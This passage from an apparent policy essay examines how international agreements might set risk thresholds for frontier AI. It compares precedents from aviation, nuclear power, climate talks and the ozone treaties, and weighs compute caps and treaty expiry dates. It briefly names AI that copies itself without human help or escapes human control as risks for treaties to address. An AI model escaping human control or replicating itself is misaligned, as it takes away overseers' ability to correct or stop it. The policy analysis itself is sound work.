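Aviation has a numerical limit on tolerable risk, which AI lacks. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. The regulator sets this limit and every manufacturer has to meet it, so an airline cannot decide that its own passengers will tolerate more risk.

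The OECD account of the Paris meeting discusses this comparison under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier models are new and keep changing, that there is little data on past accidents, and that people can use the same model for almost anything. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds.

The objection is partly right. Jackson and colleagues describe how the first large study of reactor safety, in 1975, estimated the probability of disasters that had hardly ever happened. Its researchers broke a disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. They could do this without a long record of meltdowns because they knew roughly how a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can list the failures of a general-purpose AI system this way, because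 its uses are open-ended and its workings are obscure. So the newness of AI is a poor reason to wait, but there is good reason to distrust a figure such as one in a billion when what could go wrong has no boundary.

### The case for a bright line

Some researchers would avoid probabilities altogether. States banned biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines without first agreeing how many deaths a year would be tolerable. They decided that these weapons should not exist, which avoided arguments over risk estimates. Similar proposals for AI would forbid certain capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help, or limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

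A compute limit has several advantages for a treaty. Powerful chips come from a few suppliers and fill large buildings, so inspectors have something to look for. The limit applies before training starts, when stopping is easiest. A company can't avoid it by using an optimistic risk model. It could also be a focal point, as 2°C was, because everyone would understand it in the same way.

A limit on computing power is hard to set and hard to keep useful. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for the level at which international rules should begin, and these range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Developers also find ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a model trained at the limit three years after the treaty was signed would match one that had needed eight times as much at signing. The same limit would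 then permit far more dangerous models. A temperature limit stays useful for longer because advances in programming don't change how much harm 2°C of warming does.

Koessler and colleagues think compute should only select models for closer inspection. Scholefield and colleagues take a similar position in their proposed treaty, which would require audits of developers who exceed a certain amount of compute and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risk was unacceptable. That seems the best use of a compute limit, though the institutes would still have to decide what "unacceptable" means. The case for a hard cap is stronger if the goal is to halt or slow the whole field, because a cap can do that without closely tracking each model's risk.

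### What people have learned from the climate talks

In *After Paris*, policy researcher Jared Perlo (2025) urges governments to start negotiating binding AI agreements before scientists agree on the danger, as the first COP did in 1995. He points out that it took 21 COPs to produce the Paris Agreement, whose emission cuts are not binding, and argues that governments will not have that long to act on AI. He also notes that the Kyoto Protocol lost the United States because it exempted China from cuts.

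Starting early is sensible, but it did not make the climate talks fast. They were slow mainly because governments disagreed over who should pay, and starting sooner would not have settled that. Perlo's point about Kyoto is stronger, because an AI agreement that bound American companies but not Chinese ones would probably fail in the same way.

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a summer 2026 blog post, someone who has long worked on climate change warns against building "a cliff that wasn't there". People came to see 1.5°C as the edge of disaster, and campaigners had to explain in 2024 that passing it for a year did not mean defeat. The writer sees a similar fixation in arguments about when AI will match human intelligence, recommends preparations that would help whichever forecast proves right, and regrets that the climate movement treated adaptation as surrender for so long.

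This is good advice for harms that grow gradually, and strengthening computer networks or disease surveillance would be worthwhile at almost any level of AI risk. It is less clearly right for loss of control, where harm might jump suddenly at a threshold that nobody can locate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players did much worse when they did not know where the threshold was. Telling governments that a threshold exists would not help much if they still could not locate it.

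Coal was India's obvious way to bring electricity to people who had none. The same post understates this benefit when it argues that restraint is harder to defend for AI because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. With both coal and AI, the people who would gain from the technology have a serious claim, and they will not agree to a limit that ignores it.

*AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank CFG, follows the example of radiology and food safety, where experts set provisional limits while the data are poor. It asked governments to agree at the Paris summit on interim thresholds, described in words and combined with a ceiling on compute, and to improve them over time. The reviews of the climate goal suggest that improving them would be hard, because a provisional limit tends to become permanent if changing it requires everyone's consent.

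### An agreement with an end date

One way to prevent this is to make the limit expire. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement might end, using the Paris Agreement, the ozone treaties and several arms control treaties as precedents. None sets conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would lapse. Their provisions for ending mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

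Finke imagines a five-year cap on training compute that the NATO countries and China have signed. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. The members would then have to agree to those conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

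Finke's plan reverses the order of the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states promised to study the problem and left binding cuts for later. Finke would impose the restriction at once and then study how to loosen it, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

A member could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, compared with a year under the Paris Agreement. Finke includes this clause mainly because a country outside the agreement might realistically be able to build frontier AI, and would otherwise leave it out. The notice period is based on how quickly such a country could catch up, since the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. The clause might make a state that feared being trapped more willing to sign. But little except their reputations would keep members in the agreement, and the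 United States has left the Paris Agreement twice without any penalty.

The expiry date in Finke's plan also means that deadlock after five years could end the limit, whereas deadlock in the climate talks preserves the existing one. A state that wanted no cap would only have to refuse every proposal. Keeping the cap in force until the members agree to raise it would remove this temptation, but it would also bring back the limit that nobody can revise, and some states might then refuse to join.
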